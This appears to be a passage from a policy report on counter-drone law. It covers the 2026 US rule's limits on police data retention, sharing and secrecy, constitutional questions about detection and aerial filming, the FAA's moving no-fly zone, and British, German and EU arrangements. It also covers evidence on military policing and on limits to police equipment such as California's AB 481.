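A Remote ID broadcast contains no name, but the FAA's registration records include the owner's name, and the June 2025 executive order directed the agency to give police automatic access to those records.

Radio sensors that decode the signals between a drone and its operator can obtain steering commands and live video. Police may therefore end up with footage of people who have no connection to the drone. Many drones also use the same frequencies as home Wi-Fi, so a badly configured sensor might pick up unrelated communications.

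### What police may keep and share

The July 2026 rule's privacy protections are based on the category of "control communications", which DHS and DOJ define as the signals that navigate or command a drone. The definition includes the operator's location and the drone's identifier if police needed the SAFER SKIES Act's exemption from surveillance law to get them. It includes video only when the pilot is steering by it because other navigation data are missing or inadequate.

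Police may intercept only what they need to detect or stop a threatening drone, and must use the narrowest settings that work. They must stop intercepting a video stream once it becomes apparent that nobody is using it to steer the drone. If a system has to read the signals of every drone in range, police must delete each drone's signals once they have ruled it out as a threat. If a detection system stays in place for more than 30 days, the department must check at least every quarter that it is not collecting too much.

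Police must delete other control communications when they no longer need them, and within 180 days at most. They can keep the data longer for a criminal investigation or prosecution, a lawsuit, or a continuing security operation, or if another law requires it. An open case file is enough to justify keeping data for a criminal case, but for a security operation police must identify a specific threat and review the data every 90 days. A year-long plan to protect a stadium does not qualify by itself. The department must tell the FBI whenever it keeps records past the limit.

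Counter-drone teams also face limits on sharing what they intercept. If a sensor locates a drone pilot whom detectives want to question about a burglary, the team may not pass on the intercepted location for that case unless police could lawfully have obtained it another way. Police usually could have if the drone broadcasts Remote ID, since those broadcasts are meant for the public. The restriction therefore gives the most protection to pilots whose drones do not broadcast Remote ID, including those who are breaking the rules.

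Each department must keep a searchable log for at least six years, showing when and why it used its counter-drone powers, what happened to the data and who received them. The log is kept longer than most of the data, which lets federal auditors check that police deleted the data. The rule does not give the public access to the log.

| Data | Federal time limit under the rule | Limits on sharing |
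|---|---|---|
| Control communications of a suspect drone | 180 days, with exceptions | Drone-related enforcement or aviation safety |
| Control communications of a drone found harmless | Delete as soon as practicable | No use beyond judging the threat |
| Irrelevant material captured by accident | Delete as soon as practicable | No sharing |
| Anonymous statistics ("pattern data") | None | Department's own policy, after a check on anonymity |
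| Cameras, radar and microphones | None | Department's own policy |

The table leaves out material that police capture by accident and then judge relevant to "law enforcement", such as video of an assault in a car park. Police may keep this material, but the rule's 180-day limit and sharing restrictions apply only to control communications. On its wording alone, the rule would therefore require police to treat a drone's steering commands more carefully than its pictures. The Act's privacy section covers communications to or from a drone more generally and may fill the gap.

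None of these provisions binds federal teams, or local officers whom the FBI has sworn in as temporary federal officers. Both groups follow the Act and their own agencies' policies.

### A news drone over a protest

The rule bars police from using their counter-drone powers "solely" to monitor, deter or disrupt people who are exercising First Amendment rights. If a photographer flew a drone over a protest to film officers firing tear gas, police could act against the drone mainly to stop the filming and still satisfy that clause, as long as they had any other reason, such as the danger of the drone falling on the crowd.

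The rule is stricter about the decision to bring the drone down. Officers may not treat protected activity as a sign of danger, so they have to ignore the filming and ask whether anything else about the flight is dangerous. Often something will be, because the listed signs include flight in restricted airspace and interference with the "operational mission" of a protected place. Even then, the duty to use the least disruptive method should lead officers to speak to the photographer instead of jamming the drone.

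The Constitution may protect the photographer better than the word "solely" does. Under *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a person who shows that protected speech helped motivate an official's action can win unless the government proves that it would have done the same anyway. The rule requires police to respect the First Amendment, so they cannot use a pretext just because the "solely" clause would allow it. But a court would decide this long after the protest.

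At events where people are exercising protected rights, police must minimise the information they collect about those people and may not use counter-drone data to build records on anyone because of their speech.

### Statistics and cameras

Pattern data are statistics about drone activity across several operations, and police may keep them indefinitely. Departments have good reason to want them, because a chart of flights by month can show whether a prison has a growing problem without naming anyone. But each department sets its own anonymity standards, including how many flights it must combine before publishing a figure. In a rural county with one keen hobbyist, a statistic such as "most flights begin near the lake on Sunday mornings" identifies that person to any neighbour. The rule requires departments to assess this risk but sets no minimum group size.

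The rule does not cover cameras, radar or microphones because using them does not ordinarily breach wiretap law. This matters little for radar, which doesn't show who launched a drone. But a city that buys cameras to watch for drones can point them at the street and keep the footage for as long as state and local law allow. Anne Toomey McKenna, a lawyer who has advised police on drones, argues in an article that Techdirt republished in July 2026 that officials justified much of the World Cup's surveillance spending by citing the danger of drones. The federal government put more than $1 billion into security for the tournament, although that total also paid for bomb squads and SWAT teams.

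### Secrecy

Police must treat information that links a system's capabilities to a particular operation as sensitive, including its radio frequencies, location and weaknesses. They must use whatever state law allows to withhold these details in public records requests and civil lawsuits. In criminal cases, they should work with prosecutors to limit testimony to what is needed to prove the offence.

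Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew which frequencies a city could jam would use others. But the same details help a defendant argue that police found the drone's operator through an illegal search, and help a drone's owner argue that police were careless. For years, secrecy agreements similarly kept judges from learning about cell-site simulators.

The new provisions are milder than those agreements. They do not require police to break public records law, courts can order disclosure, and each department must have a way to notify the public that it may use counter-drone powers. The rule does not let the FBI ask prosecutors to drop a case to protect a secret. Still, a photographer who read a general notice that a city owns a jammer would not know whether police had used it last Saturday, and departments must mark their reports to the federal government as sensitive.

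### What can the owner of a wrongly destroyed drone do?

The July 2026 rule doesn't set up a claims process or give drone owners any new rights they can enforce in court, though it leaves their existing rights in place. If police confiscate a drone and try to keep it, the owner can contest that under state forfeiture law, but if they destroy it, the owner must either sue or persuade the city to pay.

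A drone owner whose property local police destroy would mainly sue under section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. Destroying someone's property is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so a court would ask whether it was reasonable given what the officer knew. If an operator reasonably mistook a wedding photographer's drone for an attacker's, the photographer would lose the suit. Even an unreasonable mistake might go without compensation, because officers have qualified immunity unless earlier cases had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful, and few cases concern drones. Cities lack that immunity, but the owner would have to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation.

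Other claims also face obstacles. The rule lets officers who comply with it act despite state law, so a city could argue that the owner cannot sue under state law for the damage. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023) a federal appeals court denied compensation to a Texas woman after police wrecked her house to reach an armed fugitive, ruling that the damage was necessary in an emergency. Section 1983 does not cover federal officers, and a claim against the federal government can fail if the officer was using discretion on a policy matter.

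Defenders of the government's position usually argue that destroying a drone in an emergency satisfies due process if the owner has a remedy afterwards. A counter-drone lawyer makes this argument in an article for Autonomy Global, but also recommends that police notify owners promptly, explain their reasons and offer a simple way to seek compensation. The rule requires none of these steps. Without them, many owners would not pursue a claim, since a consumer drone may be worth less than a lawyer's first bill. Another federal statute, section 1988, lets courts award legal fees to people who win section 1983 claims, but this helps only those who expect to win.

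### Is detecting a drone a search?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, which usually means police need a warrant. Congress exempted trained officers from the wiretap laws, but it cannot exempt them from the Fourth Amendment. To read a drone's signals without a warrant, they need either an emergency or other recognised exception, or a ruling that reading the signals is not a search.

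Defenders of warrantless detection compare it to reading a number plate, since drones fly in public view and Remote ID is designed to be read. The leading case, *Brennan v. Dickson*, supports them. A drone user and his drone-racing company challenged the Remote ID requirement, and Pillard (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drone systems during flight. But the court considered the requirement in the abstract and did not decide whether police could store the broadcasts for months and reconstruct where a particular person had been.

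Courts have become more protective when the government can track people's movements. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records that showed a man's past movements. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled against a program in which aeroplanes filmed most of Baltimore in daylight and police kept the images for 45 days. Although people appeared only as dots, police could follow them to their homes.

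Sensors collect much less about a drone pilot, because they detect nothing when the drone is packed away. A weekend hobbyist's flight records would reveal little, but those of a photographer who flies every working day would show which protests, factories and jails the photographer had covered. The 180-day limit would not apply if police compiled those records from Remote ID broadcasts alone, so the strongest Fourth Amendment case would probably involve data that the limit does not cover.

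A court is more likely to treat intercepting a drone's live video as a search, because the pilot does not broadcast it for the public to watch. Police facing an approaching drone could probably rely on the emergency exception. They would have a weaker case for recording video from a drone they had already judged harmless.

### Filming the police from the air

Most federal appeals courts recognise a First Amendment right to record police doing their jobs in public. Two leading cases, *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) and *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2017), both involved people filming with phones. The government may still reasonably limit where and how people film, if the limits are viewpoint-neutral and leave other ways to gather the news.

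Courts have been less protective of drones. In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), a federal appeals court upheld Texas limits on drone photography and on flights over places such as prisons and stadiums. Another appeals court upheld Michigan's ban on using drones to find game that hunters have shot, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Law360's *High Court Leaves Intact Mich. Drone Hunting Restrictions*. Neither case concerned filming police, but they suggest that a right to record with a phone will not automatically extend to recording with a drone.

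Governments have seldom needed to intercept aircraft to stop aerial filming, because they can close the airspace. In August 2014, after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed 18-year-old Michael Brown, the FAA restricted 37 square miles of airspace for 12 days at the request of local police. The police cited safety, after reports of shots fired at one of their helicopters. The Associated Press later obtained recordings of calls in which an FAA manager said of the police, "They didn't want media in there." The restriction mainly kept out news helicopters. The police's safety argument might have satisfied a rule that barred them only from acting "solely" against the press.

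During the 2016 protests against an oil pipeline at Standing Rock, the journalist and drone operator Myron Dewey filmed the authorities spraying protesters with fire hoses in sub-zero weather. Dewey and other drone operators had their drones shot at and faced arrests and criminal charges, and the FAA granted the authorities a flight restriction, according to the ACLU's *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union, Center for Democracy & Technology* (2026).

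### The moving no-fly zone of 2026

On 16 January 2026 the FAA banned drones nationwide from flying within 3,000 feet to the side of, or 1,000 feet above, facilities and "mobile assets" of the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, including ground vehicle convoys and their escorts. The ban therefore covered about one square mile around each convoy and moved with it. Pilots risked criminal charges, fines and the loss of their licences, and agencies could destroy a drone that they judged a credible threat. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026) includes the full text of the ban.

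The ban came during large protests over immigration enforcement in Minneapolis, where an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had killed a woman named Renee Good. ICE belongs to Homeland Security, and its agents often drive unmarked cars. An unmarked convoy coming down the road could therefore put a legal flight in violation without the pilot having any way to know. The notice let people with an overriding public interest arrange flights in advance with the agencies, and its examples included firefighting and disaster response. It did not mention journalism, and a reporter who asked permission would have alerted the agents to the filming.

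Security officials have to protect convoys from drones that can follow or attack them, and a fixed no-fly zone cannot move with a convoy. But a secret moving zone is poorly suited to this problem, because an attacker would ignore the ban, while a careful photographer who didn't know where the zone was would not fly a drone anywhere. Zoldi pointed out in *Mobile No‑Fly Bubbles and Moving Targets* that the notice had expanded a restriction around fixed military sites and did not define "escorts".

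The press and drone businesses quickly opposed the ban. On 28 January a coalition that included EFF, the New York Times and the Washington Post demanded that the FAA withdraw it, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge*. The Drone Service Providers Alliance, a trade group, also criticised it. On 16 March Robert Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist, asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike it down. He argued that the ban was arbitrary, exceeded the FAA's authority, was too vague to obey and violated the First Amendment when applied to newsgathering.

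Levine's lawyers filed an emergency motion on 10 April. Five days later the FAA replaced the ban with an advisory that carries no flight prohibition or criminal penalty, according to DroneXL (2026). Pilots now need only take care near the vehicles. But the advisory, published by EFF, still includes a warning that agencies may seize or destroy drones they judge a credible threat. A photographer following an ICE convoy with a drone no longer commits an offence merely by flying it nearby, but may still lose it if an agent wrongly judges it a threat.

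The lawsuit was still pending on 21 September. Levine's lawyer, Grayson Clary, told Ars Technica that the FAA had retreated to avoid defending the ban in court. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed rule is gone, but they can continue to hear it if the government could bring the rule back. *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction* (Cope, 2026) describes a brief in which EFF, the ACLU and two photographers' associations urged the court to strike down the original ban.

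Vagueness looks like Levine's strongest argument, because it does not depend on how much protection a court gives to aerial photography. Drone pilots cannot comply with a boundary that moves with an unmarked car. If the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the ban is lawful, no ruling will prevent the FAA from imposing a similar one during the next wave of protests.

The ACLU and the MacArthur Justice Center have sued Homeland Security for documents about retaliation against people who film federal agents, according to Law360's *ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*.

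### What the public comments asked for

The July 2026 rule took effect before the public could comment because the departments invoked a good-cause exception, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that the departments then invited comments on several points, including how long police may keep data. Respondents included airport executives and the US Chamber of Commerce.

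Civil liberties groups set out their concerns in July, in comments on a related FAA proposal. The proposal would let operators of fixed sites in 16 sectors, including chemical plants, dams, data centres and government buildings, apply for drone restrictions lasting up to five years. The ACLU, EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center accepted that some sites face a serious threat. They also approved of the proposal's safeguards, such as public notice and a requirement to show that damage to a site would have a "debilitating" regional or national effect.

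Their main objection was that the proposal left out journalism. An amateur's drone in Texas had revealed pig's blood flowing from a slaughterhouse into a waterway, which led to criminal charges. In April 2025 a Reuters drone photographed detainees at an immigration centre in Texas spelling out "SOS" with their bodies. A company or jail with something to hide has more reason to apply for a restriction. The proposal's exemption for drones in transit would not help reporters much, because a drone would have to cross the site as quickly as possible and its pilot would have to notify the site's operator first.

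The groups asked the FAA to weigh the effect on newsgathering in each decision, to reject photography as a security risk and to publish reports of incursions. They also wanted applicants to prove that a restriction would help, since a ban does not stop an attacker who ignores it. At the World Cup, flight restrictions did help in one way, by leaving officers with fewer lawful flights to rule out. That benefit depends on having a team on site, so it justifies a match-day restriction better than a five-year one over an unguarded substation.

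The ACLU (2026) had complained more broadly in March that security rules are keeping ordinary people from flying drones while police and companies fly over them. People living under those flights may also not be able to find out whose drones they are. A department could reduce that imbalance by publishing its flights, as Chula Vista does, without giving up any counter-drone power.

No police organisation is publicly known to have answered these objections in detail. Police and state officials have mostly asked for training, money and more officers. The nearest thing to a reply came from the FBI's Mike Torphy, before the rule appeared. He told a conference of police drone users that "you are breaking the law, you're just being allowed to break the law", and that they must therefore stay within the limits Congress set. In *Breaking the Law Within the Law*, Adams, a contributor from the counter-drone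 company DroneShield, reports that Torphy described time-limited missions, written privacy policies and federal audits as the main safeguards. Officers also learn to ask whether a drone's pilot is an unaware hobbyist.

These safeguards address careless or excessive use by trained officers, but they don't cover the cameras outside the rule or the FAA's power to close airspace. The civil liberties groups have asked for published incident reports, which would give outsiders information that the audits keep within government.

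## How do other countries divide drone defence between police and armed forces?

Congress let the American armed forces and a few federal departments bring down drones years before it gave local police the same power. In Britain, police can interfere with drones, but soldiers still need new legislation to jam one over their own barracks. Germany also relies mainly on police, and its constitution restricts soldiers more tightly than the Posse Comitatus Act restricts American ones.

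European governments also face a somewhat different danger, from drones that may be flown for a foreign state. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that drone incidents over Germany have risen since Russia invaded Ukraine, that the pilots are often untraceable, and that experts suspect Russia is behind many of the flights. A threat from a foreign state is a stronger reason to involve the army than a hobbyist filming a match, but the officer who first sees a drone usually cannot tell who is flying it.

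### Britain: a police power that soldiers want

British police counter drones under Part III of the Police Act 1997, which lets senior officers authorise interference with property or radio signals in cases of serious crime. Bird & Bird's legal note *Bill to tackle emissions from planes and illegal drone use* explains that it was unclear how many drone offences the Act covered when drone sightings shut Gatwick Airport in December 2018. Parliament settled the matter in 2021 by extending the power to a list of drone offences. It also let senior prison authorities authorise counter-drone measures, according to the UK government's *New powers for the police to enforce drone laws*. In December 2024 ministers asked Parliament to add offences committed with drones around sensitive national security sites, according to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2024).

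An American officer must judge whether a drone is a credible threat, while a British senior officer asks whether interfering with it is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect a listed offence. Some of those offences consist only of flying where the pilot lacks permission, so a drone can qualify without looking dangerous, and careless owners depend on the proportionality requirement for protection. Independent commissioners, who are serving or former senior judges, receive notice of British authorisations under Part III and can quash them, whereas no judge routinely sees an American police department's plan.

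Other powers in the 2021 law target the pilot. According to the *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), police can order someone to land a drone, search people and vehicles, and enter premises with a warrant. These powers work better against a tourist flying a camera drone than against an autonomous drone.

The UK armed forces have no equivalent power. The Ministry of Defence's civilian police force can obtain authorisations, but it does not have officers permanently at every site. Military police can routinely authorise action only against people subject to military law. Ordinary police forces have helped in a small number of incidents, according to the UK government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* (2026), a ministry memorandum. Reported drone incidents near defence sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025.

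The Armed Forces Bill would fill the gap with a procedure in two stages, described in the Ministry of Defence's *Armed Forces Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026):

1. A senior officer or official, equivalent in rank to a chief constable, authorises the use of approved equipment at a named site or type of property. The authorisation must be in writing and can last up to 12 months.
2. Before anyone uses the equipment, the person responsible for the site must be satisfied that using it is necessary and proportionate.

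Splitting the decision between two people deals with the shortage of time better than a single approval would. The senior officer assesses the general threat to the site months in advance, and someone on the spot assesses the particular drone. In urgent cases, a less senior person can give oral authorisation for 72 hours and renew it once.

The bill lets soldiers act against drones anywhere in the United Kingdom, but only to protect defence sites and property. If they seize a drone and do not return it, they must hand it to a police officer within a set time, which leaves the criminal investigation with the police. Authorised action would be "lawful for all purposes", apart from certain breaches of surveillance law, so if soldiers wrongly destroyed a drone, its owner would have little basis for suing. For testing and training, the bill removes only criminal liability, so someone harmed by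 an accident during an exercise could have a stronger claim than if the harm came from a mistake during an operation.

Outside oversight of the armed forces looks weaker than that of police. Ministers promised accountability and review measures, but the ministry's description of the provisions in the June 2026 version of the bill does not mention the judicial commissioners. Ministers could add offences to the bill's list with Parliament's approval, but that alone would not let soldiers defend an airport, because the power covers only defence areas and property. The government had considered later extending the power to places such as airports, according to Army Recognition's *UK to grant troops clear legal authority to neutralize drones near bases* (2025).

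The two Houses of Parliament were still settling amendments to the bill on 1 December 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026). The law that maintains the armed forces' system of discipline lapses at the end of the year unless they renew it. One expert told Forces News' *Armed Forces get more powers to down rogue drones* that even if the bill passed, the new power was unlikely to make much difference in the short term.

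### Germany: soldiers as a last resort

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows the armed forces to act at home only for defence or where its text expressly permits. The main exception relevant to drones is Article 35, which lets a state ask for soldiers to help its police in a natural disaster or an especially serious accident. If the danger reaches beyond one state, the federal government may send soldiers itself, but must withdraw them if the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, demands it. The drafters of these rules wanted to stop governments from using the army against political opponents again.

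After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany's Bundestag prepared for the possibility of a hijacked airliner by passing the Aviation Security Act of 2005. The Act let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane that somebody was about to use against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006.

The first objection concerned the passengers. The state would be killing innocent people to save others, which would treat them as mere objects and violate their right to life and human dignity. The court added that this objection did not apply to an aircraft carrying no one, or only the attackers. The dignity argument therefore does not prevent the state from shooting down drones.

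The second reason did apply to drones. The court held that Article 35 let soldiers help the police only with the sort of weapons police could use, which ruled out a fighter's missiles. So the power was void even for an empty aircraft. In 2012 the full court relaxed this rule and accepted that soldiers may use military weapons under Article 35, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic proportions. It also held that the federal government as a whole must make the decision when the danger crosses state borders, even in an emergency.

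Until 2026, German soldiers helping the states against drones could not use jammers or weapons, according to the Bundestag Interior Committee's report on a bill to change this, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 February with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD, and the Bundesrat let it through on 6 March. Soldiers can now jam or shoot down drones when the civilian authorities ask for help, and the defence ministry can authorise operations, according to Gamereactor's *Germany grants military broader powers to counter drones*, which relays a Reuters report.

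An ordinary law cannot lower the threshold that Germany's constitution sets for deploying soldiers, however. A drone carrying explosives towards a chemical plant could plausibly threaten a catastrophe, but one photographing a power station probably does not, and much of what worries German officials is closer to the second case. Soldiers also have to be close enough to help. If asked, the defence ministry could station a jamming team at an airport during a week of repeated sightings, but it could hardly get one to a stadium while a drone was already approaching.

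In Germany, police handle most drone defence. State police normally deal with private and commercial drones, while the Federal Police protect places such as railways and airports, according to the Bundestag's research service. Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate have written specific drone powers into their police laws. The Bavarian government has proposed similar powers that would also cover other unmanned vehicles, such as ground robots, whereas the American rules cover only aircraft.

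Germany's Federal Police opened a counter-drone unit near Berlin on 2 December 2025. It will have up to 130 officers, who can deploy across the country to detect, intercept or shoot down drones, according to the Associated Press (2025). Table.Media's *Federal police set up new drone defense unit* (2025) reports that the government set aside more than €100 million for drone protection in 2025 and 2026. A mobile national unit, like the regional teams proposed in the United States, can protect only as many places at once as it has teams.

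As in New York, the unit began work while lawmakers were still considering its powers. In October 2025 the cabinet had approved a draft Federal Police Act that would expressly allow officers to intercept and shoot down drones, according to heise online's *Federal government*. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, defended the draft before the Bundestag in July 2026 (*Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*). The draft referred to "suitable technical means", and members of parliament asked the government which means it had in mind, according to a written answer published by the Bundestag. Such wording lets police adopt new equipment without a new law, but it gives the public less information than the American lists of approved systems.

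When the Bundestag amended the aviation law, it also called on the government to let operators of critical infrastructure, not just the police and army, act against drones, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026). The United States is still collecting figures on whether to allow this. In August, the opposition Greens, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2026), argued that many gaps in protection remained and that most of the interior minister's measures were symbolic. The minister, Dobrindt, expects an "arms race" between police equipment and drones, so neither side regards the present arrangement as settled.

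### What the European Union adds

The European Commission published a counter-drone plan on 11 February 2026. It focuses on civilian internal security and complements national measures, so it does not give police or soldiers the power to stop drones. Each country still decides who has that power.

The European Commission proposes voluntary joint purchasing, certification of counter-drone systems and requirements that the systems work together, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on drone and counter drone security* (2026). It also recommends that each country appoint a national drone security coordinator, ERTICO's *New action plan on drone and counter drone security* (2026) reports. EUbusiness' *EU announces action plan to counter drone threats* lists emergency response teams among the planned measures.

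Certification could save cities from having to choose equipment in a hurry, as the World Cup hosts did. A shared technical standard also matters more in Europe, where a drone can cross a border within minutes. But the purchasing scheme is voluntary, and countries that buy the same jammer could still have different laws on who may use it.

### The arrangements side by side

| | Who may act | With what | On whose order | Under what review |
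|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, local police | Certified officers | Federally listed equipment | The department's senior official | Federal audits and reports after each mitigation |
| Britain, police and prisons | Police and prison staff | Authorised equipment | Senior police or prison officials | Judicial commissioners |
| Britain, armed forces (bill) | Military and ministry personnel, to protect defence sites | Approved equipment | A senior officer, then the person responsible for the site | Ministry's own measures |
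| Germany, police | State police, or Federal Police at places such as airports | Technical means, which vary with the state's law | Police commanders | Courts, if someone sues |
| Germany, armed forces | Soldiers helping the civilian authorities | Jammers or weapons | Defence ministry, or the whole government if several states are in danger | Courts, and the Bundesrat for deployments across state borders |

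In all three countries the police are responsible for ordinary public places. None of these governments treats using soldiers as a full substitute for equipping police. Britain's bill would free local police from some calls to military bases, but they would still be responsible for every football match.

### Do soldiers do less harm than militarized police?

One answer to the objection that military transfers make police resemble soldiers is to use soldiers for the few tasks that need them, instead of equipping police. Several Latin American and Caribbean countries already use troops for everyday policing, usually because the police are weak and crime is high. Their experience is the best evidence of what happens when soldiers do police work, although these soldiers patrolled streets and did not guard airspace.

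The strongest study comes from Colombia, where soldiers repeatedly and intensively patrolled crime hot spots in the city of Cali under a program called Plan Fortaleza. Blair and Weintraub (2023), in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, evaluated the program in a randomised trial. The sample was 1,255 city blocks, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Military Policing Program in Colombia*. Because the patrolled blocks were chosen at random, they were no more likely than the others to have trouble without the patrols, so the trial avoids the selection problem in most studies of surplus equipment.

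The researchers combined official records of crime and human rights complaints with surveys of more than 10,000 residents and reports from civilian monitors who observed the patrols. While the patrols were running, they found little to no credible evidence that the patrols reduced crime or made residents feel safer. After the patrols ended, crime probably increased in the blocks the soldiers had visited.

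Residents surveyed reported more human rights abuses where soldiers had patrolled, but official records and monitors' observations did not show an increase. Official records could miss abuse if victims don't file complaints, and monitors could miss it if soldiers behave better when watched. Survey answers can include rumours, and people who saw soldiers on their street may have been readier to report mistreatment. An earlier draft was titled *Military Policing Exacerbates Crime and Human Rights Abuses*. The published title is more cautious, which fits the evidence better.

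Blair and Weintraub also studied the patrols' political effects. Blair (2025), in *Mano dura*, drew on the same patrols and on interviews with residents, among other evidence. Although the patrols had not reduced crime, residents thought better of the military afterwards and wanted it to do more policing. They also became more supportive of extrajudicial punishment and of military coups as a response to rising crime. These findings suggest that mission creep can occur without commanders seeking a larger role, since the public may ask for one whether or not the first deployment succeeded.

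The evidence from Mexico is less rigorous but covers a far larger deployment. President Felipe Calderón sent troops against drug cartels in December 2006, and yearly homicides roughly tripled by 2011. The rise alone proves little, because the government sent soldiers where it expected violence. A study of past deployments there found that complaints of human rights violations increased when the armed forces took on police work, according to The World (2023). Complaints are an imperfect measure, as the disagreement in Cali shows, but the increase in Mexico is consistent with the residents' answers.

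Mexico also shows how hard it can be to withdraw soldiers. In 2019 it created a National Guard, which the constitution described as civilian, to take over from the troops, but in 2024 it amended the constitution to put the Guard under the defence ministry.

None of this shows how soldiers would use a jammer. The patrols in Cali put soldiers among residents night after night, and any abuse would have come from those encounters. A crew watching a radar beside an airport need not question or search anybody. The trial also compared blocks that soldiers patrolled with blocks they did not, so it did not test whether better-equipped police would have done more good or less harm. It took place in one very violent city, in a country with a long internal war, where residents may see soldiers differently from people in Munich or Manchester.

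The evidence from Latin America becomes more relevant once the drone is on the ground. Somebody then has to find the pilot, ask questions and perhaps make an arrest, which is the kind of police work that went badly there when soldiers did it. Britain's bill sensibly sends seized drones to the police. If soldiers also searched the surrounding streets, its approach would look much more like Plan Fortaleza.

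Using soldiers against drones also carries risks. Near Fort Hancock, Texas, troops destroyed a drone that belonged to another American agency, using a more powerful weapon than any local police department had. Posting soldiers at a stadium would spare the police from militarizing, but the crowd would face at least as much danger from falling wreckage.

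## Which limits on police equipment have worked?

British and German laws mainly limit who may act against a drone. American governments have also tried to limit what police own, through presidential orders, state laws, city council votes and suspension from the surplus program. Some of these limits changed what departments acquired or how they used it, while others only added paperwork that many departments did not complete.

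### Presidential orders

President Obama signed Executive Order 13688 in January 2015, five months after police confronted protesters in Ferguson with military equipment. Under the resulting rules, police could no longer receive tracked armoured vehicles, armed aircraft or vehicles, guns of .50 calibre or more, grenade launchers, bayonets or camouflage uniforms. They could still get riot gear, battering rams and wheeled tactical vehicles, but only if they had federal approval and a plan for using the equipment.

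The 1033 program had issued only three of the banned types, so police had to return only those. They returned 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets by 1 April 2016, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *President Obama's Executive Order 13688*. These totals are lower than the "thousands" of bayonets and "hundreds" of launchers that the ACLU cited. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns against federal power, calls the order "largely window dressing" because the program had already banned most of the listed items or rarely supplied them. The small totals support that criticism. But the recall removed everything it covered, largely because the Pentagon still owned the equipment and had a list of who held it.

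President Trump revoked the order and its recommendations on 28 August 2017 (White House, 2017). Congress made part of the ban permanent in January 2021, when it overrode Trump's veto of a defence bill that added the current short list of banned items, such as bayonets and weaponized drones, to the surplus statute. Police could still receive automatic rifles, as The Marshall Project's *Hidden in Bill Passed Over Trump's Veto* (2021) noted, and the list in the U.S. Code does not mention .50-calibre guns or unarmed tracked vehicles.

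President Biden restored Obama's limits in May 2022 and added to them. He banned transfers of silencers, and the program recalled and destroyed 240 of them. Departments that wanted a vehicle with no commercial use had to certify that they would use it only for disasters, active shooters, hostage-takings, search and rescue, or terrorism. That condition addressed mission creep by ruling out ordinary drug raids.

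Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Sixteen days later the Defense Logistics Agency told the states that the extra conditions no longer applied. The source for these events is the findings section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Militarizing Law Enforcement Act* (2026). The bill's sponsors want tighter limits, but its dates and totals are not in dispute. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to increase the supply of surplus military assets to local police within 90 days (White House, 2025). In the same order, he told the Attorney General to review the court-supervised agreements that require some police departments to reform.

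Each set of presidential limits lasted less than three years, and a department that wanted a banned item could wait until they were revoked. The 2021 statute lasted longer, staying in force through both later changes of president. The removal of equipment also outlasted the orders, because revoking an order did not by itself return what police had given up. A department would have to apply again for a tracked vehicle, and silencers that had been destroyed could not be reissued.

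The orders seem to have had little effect on the total surplus police received. The program transferred property worth $504 million in fiscal 2017, when Obama's limits applied for all but the last month. In fiscal 2025, when Biden's limits ended after four months, it transferred $164 million. Most of that property was never subject to the limits, and the totals depend heavily on what the armed forces discard.

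The 2026 bill, which Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia and 19 co-sponsors introduced in March, would put broader limits into law. It would ban transfers of most military weapons and vehicles, with some exceptions, and require a city council or similar body to approve each acquisition after 30 days' public notice. It would also remove one incentive for mission creep by stopping the Pentagon from requiring police to show that they had used small arms or ammunition.

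### California's annual vote

California's Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), passed in 2021, requires elected officials to vote on police equipment every year. In *AB-481 Law enforcement and state agencies*, the legislature stated that police deploy military equipment more often in low-income Black and Brown communities.

The law works in a yearly cycle:

1. The department writes a policy for each type of military equipment, covering its cost, capabilities and authorized uses, and posts it online at least 30 days before a public hearing.
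2. The city council or county board votes. It may approve the policy only if it finds that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, that the policy protects people's rights, that any purchase is cost-effective, and that police have followed earlier policies or corrected their failures.
3. The department reports how it used each type of equipment, for what purposes, at what cost and with what complaints or violations.
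4. Within 30 days of that report, the department holds a public meeting. The council then votes on whether to renew its approval, and must withhold it or change the policy for any type of equipment that has not met the standards.

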